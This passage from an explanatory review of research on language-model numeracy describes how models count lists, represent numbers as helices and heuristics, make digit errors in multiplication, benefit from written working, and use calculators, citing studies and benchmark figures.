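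Qwen 32B correctly counted all 20 lists of ten common words but only one of the 20 lists of eleven. It tended to answer 12 for 11 items and 14 for 15. Gemma 27B also did worse on odd lengths than on even ones with all item types combined. Llama 70B nearly always answered too low, and OLMo 32B often gave one of a few mid-range numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11. The smaller Gemma 9B did not share Gemma 27B's difficulty with odd lengths, so these patterns can differ within a model family.

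Tokenization does not explain the errors. A sample list of 11 random strings took 49 tokens, compared with 11 for common words, yet every model was more accurate on random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Ait Hou and colleagues note that random strings are also more distinctive, which may make them easier to tell apart. More tokens therefore do not necessarily make counting harder, but the input could still contribute to the errors in other ways. A gradual loss of precision does not fit well either, because it would make Qwen 32B less accurate on 12 items than on 11, which it is not.

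Instruction training accounts for some of the gap between even and odd lengths. The base versions of the two smaller Qwen models, before that training, already did better on even lengths than on odd ones. At 32 billion parameters, instruction training widened the gap from 47 to 77 percentage points. Ait Hou and colleagues looked for a cause in OLMo's public training data but did not find one.

The models could count these lists when the prompt told them to list the items before giving the total. Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B then all scored between 97 and 100 percent. Writing at length was not enough by itself, since a version of Qwen 32B trained on the output of a reasoning model averaged only 45 percent on common words, even with its reasoning switched on.

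### Counts that do not reach the answer

Ait Hou and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream at the point where the answer begins, to test whether the models had the right count internally. On lists that a model got wrong, the probe still recovered the true count 85 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. Datta and colleagues reported a similar result for letters.

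The probe may have detected the prompt's length rather than a count. Each common word in the sample lists is one token for Qwen, so each item lengthens the prompt by exactly one token, and a probe that detects length will also get the count right. A separate limitation is that a probe trained on Qwen 32B's states for lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15 items, so the network apparently does not store the count on a scale that simply continues upwards.

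If a model has the right count and a late layer corrupts it, changing that layer should repair the answer. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed the output of one late feed-forward block and halved its strength. On lists of 11, 13 and 15 common words, this corrected 20 percent of Qwen 32B's errors and 25 percent of Qwen 14B's, but only 5.5 percent of Gemma 27B's, even though that model had similar trouble with odd lengths. Across all the lists, the change corrected 84 of Qwen 32B's wrong answers and made 182 correct ones wrong. So the block affects the answer, but there is no sign that changing it reveals a correct count. The same kind of error also seems to have different causes in different models.

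Venkatesh makes a stronger claim about repeated words, that a late feed-forward block overwrites a correct count. He tested five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For ten apples, Llama 1B and Qwen 1.5B answered 8 and Llama 3B answered 14, while Qwen 3B and 7B were right. A probe could read the number of apples almost perfectly from most layers, including in the models that failed. (The prompts again got longer with every apple.)

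His measurements only partly support the claim. In Llama 1B, he used the logit lens to read the network's predicted number just before the suspect block. For every row he tested from 8 to 15 apples, the prediction was 12 and the block changed it to 8, so for ten apples it replaced one wrong number with another. Removing the block left the answer at 8 for ten apples and changed it to 16 for twelve. In Llama 3B, replacing the block's output with its average from lists of different words corrected the answer for eleven apples, but gave 11 for ten.

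Venkatesh's tests of wording and format are more informative. Llama 3B counted ten apples correctly once commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them. Llama 1B answered 8 for ten repetitions of "apple", "cat" or "the", but 10 for ten 1s or ten 0s. A general inability to count to ten would not depend on the word or the punctuation, so these models seem to have learned to associate a particular number with a row of repeated words. Even correct answers are not clear evidence of counting apples, because Qwen 3B still answered 10 when he replaced one of the ten apples with a banana. He used only one or a few prompts for most of these tests.

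Newer models do much better on short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models correctly gave the length of lists of up to 20 items 78 percent of the time at 2 billion parameters, 96 percent at 4 billion and 100 percent at 9 billion.

### Counting in pictures

Counting objects in a picture is partly a problem of perception, because the model has to pick the objects out first. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models on images of black dots and on photographs. Nearly all answers were right for up to three or four dots. The largest number of dots that a model could count with at least 80 percent accuracy ranged from 3 for Grok 4.20 to 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.7 Flash made no mistakes on a shared set of images with up to 60 dots, but it counted correctly in only 52 percent of photographs with 8 to 80 objects. When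 it placed a numbered tag on each object it counted, it tagged only 1.3 of every 100 objects twice but missed 14.5, an error that better counting cannot correct.

### What the architecture explains

The architecture does not prevent a transformer from counting to 11 or 13. Without writing out any steps, Qwen 32B correctly counted about 95 percent of lists of 13 random strings but only 25 percent of lists of 13 common words. Qwen 72B correctly counted about 95 percent of lists of 11 common words. A wrong answer on a short list is therefore better evidence of what a model learned during training, and how the prompt posed the question, than of what transformers can compute.

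Architecture probably matters more for long inputs, where the differences between neighbouring averages become tiny and training examples are rare. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) adds repeated letters one at a time, up to 3,000, to find where current models start to fail. But a failure at some length would not by itself confirm the theory, because a model that had seen too few long lists would also fail there. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train the same network on longer lists and see whether the limit moved.

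## How do models add and multiply, and which digits go wrong?

A language model that has to complete "36 + 59 =" straight away can't write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens, as a person can, because its next token must already be the answer or its first digit. Researchers have worked out much of what small models do instead. The models' methods work well for short sums but fail on longer products, where the middle digits are wrong most often.

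### How numbers become tokens

In *Close enough?* (2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day note that Llama 3 turns any whole number of up to three digits into one token, while Qwen models give each digit its own token. Llama 3 can therefore produce 95 in one forward pass. Qwen needs two, one for each digit, but this still counts as answering at once because it writes no working in between.

A tokenizer that groups digits in threes has to cut longer numbers somewhere, and the direction matters. Cutting from the left turns 7,654 + 5,432 = 13,086 into

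765|4 + 543|2 = 130|86

The groups no longer line up by place value. The token 765 stands for 765 tens, but 130 stands for 130 hundreds, so adding 765 and 543 does not give the first token of the answer. Cutting from the right gives

7|654 + 5|432 = 13|086

Now 654 + 432 = 1,086, which supplies the last token and a 1 to carry, and 7 + 5 + 1 = 13.

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, compared cutting numbers into tokens from the left and from the right on OpenAI's models of the time, which cut from the left by default. Accuracy was up to 20 percent higher with cuts from the right, and one highly regular kind of error explained most of the difference in GPT-3.5. The model recovered the lost accuracy when it first repeated the numbers with cuts from the right. The default cuts also lowered accuracy in larger models, but by less.

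This misalignment cannot arise in models that read and write single digits, as many now do, but these models are not always better at arithmetic. On the same set of 16,991 products, Bolton and colleagues found that two single-digit models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, got 56.4 and 28.8 percent right, while Llama 3.2 3B, which does not use single digits, got 25 percent. Most of the difference in accuracy must come from what the network does with the tokens.

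### Numbers as positions on dials

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested when Llama-3-8B brings the numbers together in sums of three numbers. They stopped tokens from exchanging information about the particular numbers in the early layers, and accuracy held up until they had done this to almost half of the network. After that, the last position in the prompt needed only two layers to read the other positions, and it did the remaining computation alone. With these restrictions, the model solved 99.5 percent of the sums that the full model solved, but only 71 percent of the products of two numbers that the full model solved, so multiplication seems to rely on more of the network.

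About half of the layers combine the numbers during addition. Attention moves the numbers, and the feed-forward blocks combine them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reports the same split in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model. There the correct sum became readable only in the last layers, and later for large sums than for small ones.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give the most detailed account of the combining. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98 percent right. In all three models, much of the internal state at a number a fits a short list of quantities:

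a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a dial with T marks. The dial with 10 marks shows a number's last digit, the one with 2 marks shows whether it is odd or even, and the linear term a gives its size. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the pattern a helix.

Adding two numbers on a dial means turning it by one amount and then by the other. For 36 + 59, the dial with 10 marks turns by 6 and then by 9, which takes it once around and on to 5. The dial with 100 marks turns by 36 and then by 59, and stops at 95. In formulas, the new position follows from the old ones by a school identity:

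cos(2π(a + b)/T) = cos(2πa/T) × cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T) × sin(2πb/T)

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b, in four steps. It represents each number as a helix at that number's position, and attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position. The feed-forward blocks of layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b, and later layers convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

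To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum with a different first number, then patched in the helix fitted for the original number. This raised the original answer's score by 7.2 units, compared with 8.3 for patching in the complete original state and 3.1 for a polynomial fit with the same number of terms. Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

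That is strong evidence about how these models represent numbers when they add. The evidence that they add by rotating is weaker, because it rests largely on finding the helix for a + b at the last position, which another process could also produce. The account also fits some tasks less well. When the model had to multiply a number by 1.5, the helix recovered 5.2 of 7.9 units, while a general statistical summary of the same size recovered 6.7.

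Dials of this kind appear in more than three models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies in their number tokens were the same in every model. Other words showed no such agreement. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, the researchers pushed its internal state towards the wave pattern of the right answer, which they had to know in advance. This corrected up to 30 percent of multiplication errors. The experiment confirms that later layers use these waves, but it doesn't show whether blurred waves cause the errors.

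### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons, the units of a feed-forward block, and reached a different conclusion. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on the four basic operations. In the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent) were enough to account for most of the model's correct answers.

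Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. If another neuron raised the scores of answers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 would score highest, and a few more neurons would separate 158 from the other two. No single neuron has to identify the exact answer, because their combined effects give the correct token the highest score.

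Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". They matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one pattern, although their standard was fairly loose. A neuron matched if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60 percent with those the pattern predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a simpler version of the same idea in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it completes 36 + 59, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. The second path works like a lookup table. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that makes answers ending in 5 more likely. If the first path puts the sum near 92, the closest number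 ending in 5 is 95, so neither path needs to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens.

### Do these accounts conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because the helix describes how the network represents a number and the heuristics describe what single neurons do with it. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be using the part of the helix that repeats every 10, and one that responds to sums between 150 and 180 could be using the part that increases with the number. Anthropic's two paths are consistent with this, with the last digit coming from a repeating part and the rough size from the increasing part. Nikankin and colleagues also regard periodic features as part of a larger mechanism.

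Researchers still disagree about how the model combines the two numbers. If it rotates dials, one rule covers every pair of numbers. If it relies on many separate patterns that each cover some pairs, it will fail wherever too few of them apply. Error rates aren't enough to tell which is right, because GPT-J could get a fifth of its sums wrong either by applying an exact rule to noisy representations of the numbers or by having gaps in its collection of patterns.

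Whether these mechanisms count as algorithms depends on the definition. Rotation would count if any definite procedure does, because a perfect dial with 100 marks gives the last two digits of any sum. The same few steps of written addition work for numbers of any length, and nobody has shown this for the mechanisms described here. Transformers can learn a more orderly method when they are trained only on addition. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small one on six-digit sums, identified the algorithm it had learned, and copied it into a larger network, which then used those parts for subtraction as well.

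### Carries in longer sums

In a three-digit sum, the first digit the model writes can depend on the last digits it reads. For example, 478 + 321 = 799, but 478 + 325 = 803. The two problems differ only in the last digit of the second number, which determines whether the answer starts with 7 or 8.

Bolton and colleagues describe a measure from earlier work by Wen and colleagues that shows how close a carry is. For the hundreds column it is

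(sum of the tens digits) ÷ 10 + (sum of the ones digits) ÷ 100

and rounding it down gives the number to carry. For 478 + 321 the value is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so nothing carries. For 478 + 325 it is 0.9 + 0.13 = 1.03, so 1 carries. If a network holds this quantity only approximately, a small error can push it across the boundary and change the digit by one. Wen and colleagues found that errors in ten-digit sums do cluster near such boundaries and are often off by one.

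Something similar may happen in Gemma 2 2B, a small model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) found that most of its mistakes on three-digit sums were in the hundreds digit, which it has to write first. They then trained probes on the model's internal state at the equals sign, using sums, half of which it had got wrong. The probes recovered the correct hundreds digit more than 90 percent of the time.

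As with the counting probes, a probe that recovers the correct answer may be computing it from the inputs rather than finding it in the model's state. Sun and colleagues checked this by probing for the two input numbers at an early layer. The input digits were already easy to recover there, but the correct answer could be recovered only much later, so the probes were probably not computing the sum themselves. The researchers still prefer the cautious interpretation that the state contains partial, noisy information about the result, which the model doesn't fully use.

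### Partial products and the middle digits

Multiplication requires more intermediate results than addition. To multiply 347 by 286, one multiplies each digit of the first number by each digit of the second, which gives nine partial products, and then adds these up by column.

| Column | Partial products | Sum | Sum with carry | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7×6 | 42 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
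| Tens | 7×8, 4×6 | 80 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 7×2, 4×8, 3×6 | 64 | 72 | 2 | 7 |
| Thousands | 4×2, 3×8 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| Ten thousands | 3×2 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 99,242. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, then column k has the sum

sₖ = the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

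and the digit is the remainder after dividing sₖ plus the incoming carry by 10.

The middle digits are the hardest because their columns have the most partial products. The last digit needs only 7 × 6. The leading digits depend on all the lower columns through carries, but a good estimate of the product's size is usually enough to determine them. An estimate isn't enough for the hundreds digit, which needs the exact sum of three partial products and a carry that depends on three more.

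This is also why a rough size and a last digit are no longer enough. To pick out the right answer from the numbers with the same last digit, the estimate has to be within about 5. That is about 5 percent of 95, the answer to 36 + 59, but only 0.005 percent of 99,242.

### Why training misses the middle digits

A network could in principle learn the whole procedure in the table. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. They wrote every number with the ones digit first, so that each digit came after the lower digits whose carries it depends on.

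After ordinary training, the network got fewer than 1 percent of the products right, although about 81 percent of the individual digits were correct. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leading digit, and later the third digit from the right. It never learned the four digits in between. A network with 12 layers stopped improving at the same point.

The same two-layer design reached 100 percent accuracy with a different training method. Bai and colleagues first included the intermediate steps in the training examples, then removed them a few tokens at a time until only the problem and the answer were left and the network did the steps internally. Attention heads in the first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer retrieved the information needed for each digit of the answer. The network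 represented digits as positions in cycles of length 2, 5 and 10, much as the large models do, while the network that failed had no such pattern.

Bai and colleagues then tried a more targeted fix. Alongside the ordinary training, they trained the network to predict each column's sum, including the carry. For 347 × 286, those sums are 42, 84, 72, 39 and 9. Accuracy rose to 99 percent, so two layers are enough for the calculation, but ordinary training provides too weak a signal for the network to learn to combine the middle columns. Increasing the network's size may help more than their own larger network suggests, since they cite an earlier model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95 percent after fine-tuning.

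Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependency, because a middle digit depends on many digits scattered across the input. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, objects that this dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them in a fixed number of steps. Wei arranged the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid, where every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule for one step from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. Applied repeatedly, it multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 binary digits. Transformers trained on the same grid also learned the single step perfectly, but failed when repeating it on larger grids.

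Wei's result shows that multiplication is simple, but the setup gives the network two large advantages. The grid already contains all the partial products in the right arrangement, and the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers, reaching 4,106 for the longest. A language model that answers immediately has to work out the partial products itself, with a fixed number of layers. Wei therefore disagrees with Bai and colleagues more about what to blame for the errors than about what is hard for a transformer.

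### Which digits trained models get wrong

Models trained on ordinary text show a similar weakness. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models multiplication problems ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four digits, with nothing else in the prompt. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were usually about the right size, off by an average of 1.1 percent.

Qwen3.5-2B got about a third of the 8,991 smallest multiplication problems wrong, where both factors have at most two digits. The tens digit was wrong in 2,920 of those roughly 3,000 wrong answers. When two two-digit numbers are multiplied, the tens column has the most partial products. For two three-digit numbers, the hundreds column has the most, and the hundreds digit was wrong in about three quarters of the wrong answers.

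However, the number of partial products cannot fully explain the errors. In the 8,000 larger problems, the tens column still has two partial products, but its digit was wrong only about 620 times. A digit's place in the answer also seems to matter, though the error counts alone don't show why.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7 percent of the time. For example, 347 × 286 is 99,242, so a wrong answer of 99,262 would fit this pattern, but 99,252 would not. Picking a wrong digit at random would produce a match 44.4 percent of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits match. In the two highest columns, by contrast, 64 and 85 percent of the errors were off by one, as expected from a faulty carry.

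Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model is more reliable at tracking whether a digit is odd or even than at tracking the exact digit. That would make sense if its dial with 2 marks is more precise than its dial with 10, but they did not look inside the model to check. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5 and 67.9 percent, and absent in Llama and Gemma, whose accuracy may have been too low for any pattern to show. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model got slightly more products right than the 2-billion one, so the effect is not a sign of better arithmetic.

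### How long a product can models manage?

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, offer a simple way to predict accuracy from the problem alone. They define a product's arithmetic load as

load = (total number of digits) × (number of digits that are not zero)

so 47 × 36 has a load of 4 × 4 = 16 and 347 × 286 has a load of 36. Replacing 347 with 300 lowers it to 6 × 4 = 24, since multiplying by zero takes no work. For two numbers of equal length without zeros, the load is exactly four times the number of partial products.

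Accuracy fell steeply as the load rose, and for most models load alone explained more than half of the variation in whether an answer was right. The table shows the load at which each model's predicted accuracy falls to 50 percent for problems written in ordinary digits.

| Model | Load at 50 percent accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 |
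| Grok 4.20 | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 |

For GPT-5.4, the fitted curve implies about 99 percent accuracy on three-digit pairs without zeros, 68 percent on four-digit pairs and under 1 percent on five-digit pairs. Load is a crude measure, because 111 × 111 has the same load as 987 × 789 and involves no carrying. Balter and colleagues found that counting carries did little to improve their predictions, but in Bolton and colleagues' tests of small models, accuracy was lower on products with more carries.

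These figures do not strictly measure immediate answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, and its accuracy began to fall only near 360, with ten-digit numbers, but it produced at least ten times as many tokens as the other models.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) controlled this more tightly in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They showed 13 models ten solved examples, told them to reply with just the number, and gave them 1,000 products of four-digit numbers to compute. Most models can solve more than 90 percent of three-digit products this way, but accuracy on four-digit products varies widely between models.

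| Model | Four-digit products correct (percent) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.5 |

There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the best models are very unlikely to be recalling the answers. Their scores also show that the failure of Bai and colleagues' small network does not reflect a general limit of transformers.

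The table is a poor guide to which model is best at arithmetic. Some models wrote out working despite the instruction, and Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, so those models may have been scored on easier problems. The researchers could prevent models from writing out working in most cases by writing the start of the reply themselves, but not with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Scores also depend on how a model is set up. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3 percent through a commercial service and 90.6 percent on the researchers' own machines, where it got nothing right without the solved examples.

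The leading models could not multiply two five-digit numbers unless they could write out their working. Going from four-digit to five-digit numbers raises the number of partial products from 16 to 25 and the load from 64 to 100, while the model's number of layers stays the same.

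## What changes when a model can work step by step or call a calculator?

A model that writes out its working can do more sequential steps than its fixed number of layers allows in a single pass. A 40-layer model that writes 100 tokens of working goes through 4,000 layers in sequence before it answers. This is how models multiply numbers of more than about four digits, which is their limit when they answer without written working.

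### Running totals and carries

Parity is the simplest example. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the digits of a string of 0s and 1s, and let pᵢ be 1 if the first i digits contain an odd number of 1s and 0 if they contain an even number. Starting from p₀ = 0,

pᵢ = the remainder after dividing pᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ by 2

For 11000, the string that GPT-5.2 got wrong, the working is short.

| Digit | Sum | Running parity |
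|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 (odd) |
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 (even) |
| 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 (even) |
| 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 (even) |
| 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 (even) |

When a model writes out its working, each line depends only on the line before it and one new digit, however long the string is. Without the working, the model has to combine all the digits at once, which transformers rarely learn to do for long strings.

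Writing down the carries helps with multiplication in the same way, because the model can work out each column from that column's partial products and the carry it has just written.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, trained small transformers on the parity of strings of up to 500 digits. The models succeeded on long strings when they wrote out the running parities, even when they wrote only every second or third one. Writing a row of dots instead helped much less, even when the row was much longer than the string. So extra passes through the network are not enough, and the model also has to write down something it can use.

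Intermediate steps make training easier too. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied a harder version of the parity task, in which the network must also learn which digits matter. They proved that training on answers alone takes a great many updates, but a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update if training includes the correct intermediate parities.

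### What the theory guarantees

Theorists measure what transformers can compute by comparing them with networks of logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results, which hold for slightly idealized transformers whose numerical precision grows only slowly with the input length, n.

| Number of written steps | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
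|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of layers of gates can solve |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Also any task that needs one reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory |
| Up to a power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), which shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. A transformer cannot overwrite anything, so each token it writes records the symbol the machine wrote in one step and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the moves so far to get the machine's current place on the tape, then finds the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol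 it wrote. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that, with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a network of T logic gates can.

The theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. The gain in power also depends on the widely believed but unproved conjecture that a fixed number of layers of gates cannot solve every polynomial-time problem.

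Parity and multiplication are both in the top row of the table. In principle a transformer needs no written steps for either, so the general theory does not explain why real models do so much better at both when they write out steps. Amiri and colleagues show that if each attention head can look at only one position, the number of written steps needed for parity and for the middle digits of a product grows at least in proportion to the length of the input, while addition needs none. But real attention heads can average over many positions, and Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network used this to compute parity with no written steps. The better explanation for real models is therefore that one-pass solutions are hard to learn.

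Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, had three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer the same questions with almost no room for working and then with up to 2,048 tokens. The extra room raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, but by less than 5 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions that depend mostly on knowledge. On the mathematics problems, accuracy without working fell as the number of steps rose, while accuracy with working stayed about level. Some of the gain in mathematics may come from choosing the right calculation rather than carrying it out. On programming tasks, written reasoning raised the largest model's score by 23 points and lowered the smallest model's by 29.

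This is good evidence that room to work step by step matters most when one step depends on another. It does not confirm the theorem that inspired the test, because that theorem guarantees failure only for prompts longer than 10^(10^34) tokens.

### The cost of one calculation

Written working uses many tokens. The range of 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation comes from a study published as Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. They tested eight models from 2025 on nine kinds of task, with 500 problems of each kind. The numbers could be decimals and had up to 15 significant digits, so many products were far harder than those of four-digit numbers. An answer had to be right to 15 significant digits.

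The table shows the results for multiplication with reasoning switched off, or as low as the model allowed, and with reasoning at its maximum.

| Model | Correct, little or no reasoning (percent) | Tokens | Correct, maximum reasoning (percent) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2 | 21 | 97.8 | 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2 | 22 | 64.2 | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2 | 12 | 63.6 | 6,921 |
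| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6 | 101 | 42.2 | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6 | 22 | 27.8 | 13,698 |

Division showed the same pattern. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 6.6 to 91.4 percent, using an average of 16,165 tokens per problem. Addition was easier, and GPT-5 got 76.6 percent of sums right with minimal reasoning.

The quoted range does not fit every model. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 1,820 tokens on multiplication and got 87.2 percent right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used more than seven times as many tokens and got most of its answers wrong. Accuracy evidently depends more on how well a model uses its working than on how much it writes. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators or code but could not check this for the commercial ones, so they treat those scores as upper bounds.

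Part of the difficulty comes from how numbers are turned into tokens. Kreitner and colleagues also trained a small model, with six layers and 117 million parameters, that receives each number as a single token built from its binary form. It got 97.8 percent of products right without writing out any steps. The same network got 78.4 percent right when every digit was a token, and 29 percent with ordinary tokens. But the single-token model was poor at averaging a list, which takes several operations, and the version with ordinary tokens did far better. That may be because a model that writes its answer in several tokens gets several passes to compute it.

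*Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on algebra and arithmetic problems, with instructions to work step by step. The paper mentions no separate reasoning mode, so its results are about ordinary models writing out their working. When multiplying, the stronger models stayed above 50 percent accuracy on numbers with up to eight digits, while the weaker models' accuracy fell sharply at four digits. All of them scored zero at 15 digits. The two best models were GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024.

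Those figures overstate the models' accuracy in one respect, because Patil and colleagues accepted any answer within 0.5 percent of the right one. An answer of 99,000 would pass for 347 × 286, which is 99,242. Some of their scores for other tasks, such as 17 and 67 percent, are impossible with the 50 problems per level they describe, so the samples may have been smaller.

Patil and colleagues attribute the failure at 15 digits to the 15 × 15 = 225 pairs of digits that attention has to track, which they consider beyond any model's capacity. But a model that writes out its working does not need to track all the pairs at once. GPT-5 scored 97.8 percent on a set that included numbers of this length, so the limit does not apply to all models.

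### Calling a calculator

A calculator removes most of this cost and makes the multiplication itself exact, but the model can still make mistakes before and after it.

A model with a calculator might not use it. Sato points out that a model may work out a small product itself because it looks easy, and get it wrong. In a long task, it may also skip calls to save space.

A model with a calculator may still enter the wrong expression. If a problem describes twelve boxes of eight pencils, with five pencils missing in total, a model that enters 12 * (8 - 5) gets 36 instead of 91, even though the calculator makes no error.

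Finally, the model has to copy the result correctly and put it in the right place in the argument. Sato cites earlier work in which models' uncertainty rose sharply just after a tool returned its output, perhaps because such output looks unlike most of their training text.

A simple formula shows how these errors combine. Suppose the model calls the calculator for a share c of the problems, sets up a share s of those calls correctly and uses a share u of the correct results properly. If its accuracy without the calculator is a, then

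overall accuracy = c × s × u + (1 − c) × a

With invented values of c = 0.9, s = u = 0.99 and a = 0.7, overall accuracy is about 95 percent. Of the 5 points lost, 3 come from problems where the model never called the calculator, so a better calculator would not recover them.

Kreitner and colleagues add that even when every call succeeds, the model has to wait for each result and cannot send a calculator the quantities it works with inside a single forward pass.

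### Can a model with a calculator do arithmetic?

In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's correct answers from a tool are no evidence of what it understands. They compare the model to a student who objects to integrating by hand in an exam because software can do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to know what the student understands. Kreitner and colleagues object on more practical grounds, calling tools and long reasoning chains "crutches" that keep models from acquiring efficient number skills of their own.

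It can also be argued that a model with a calculator can do arithmetic, because arithmetic means finding the value of an expression and the model finds it. Few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers without paper, but we don't usually say that they can't multiply. For a user who wants the right total on an invoice, it makes no difference which part of the system did the sum.

Both sides are right, one about the model with a calculator and the other about the model alone. A model with a calculator can do arithmetic if it calls the calculator reliably, but this is no evidence that it can do arithmetic alone. A multiplication error made without tools is also weak evidence of how well the model will do with a calculator.

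Shojaee and colleagues also doubt that a model could write complex code or coordinate tools if it cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps. This argument is weaker, because a model can write a correct procedure that it cannot reliably carry out. Xu and Ma's code-trained models wrote correct programs for counting letters but made mistakes when they counted the letters themselves.

### The Illusion of Thinking

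The dispute over Shojaee and colleagues' main results centres on the same distinction between knowing a procedure and executing it. They tested reasoning models without tools on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

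There is a standard solution. To move n disks, move the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

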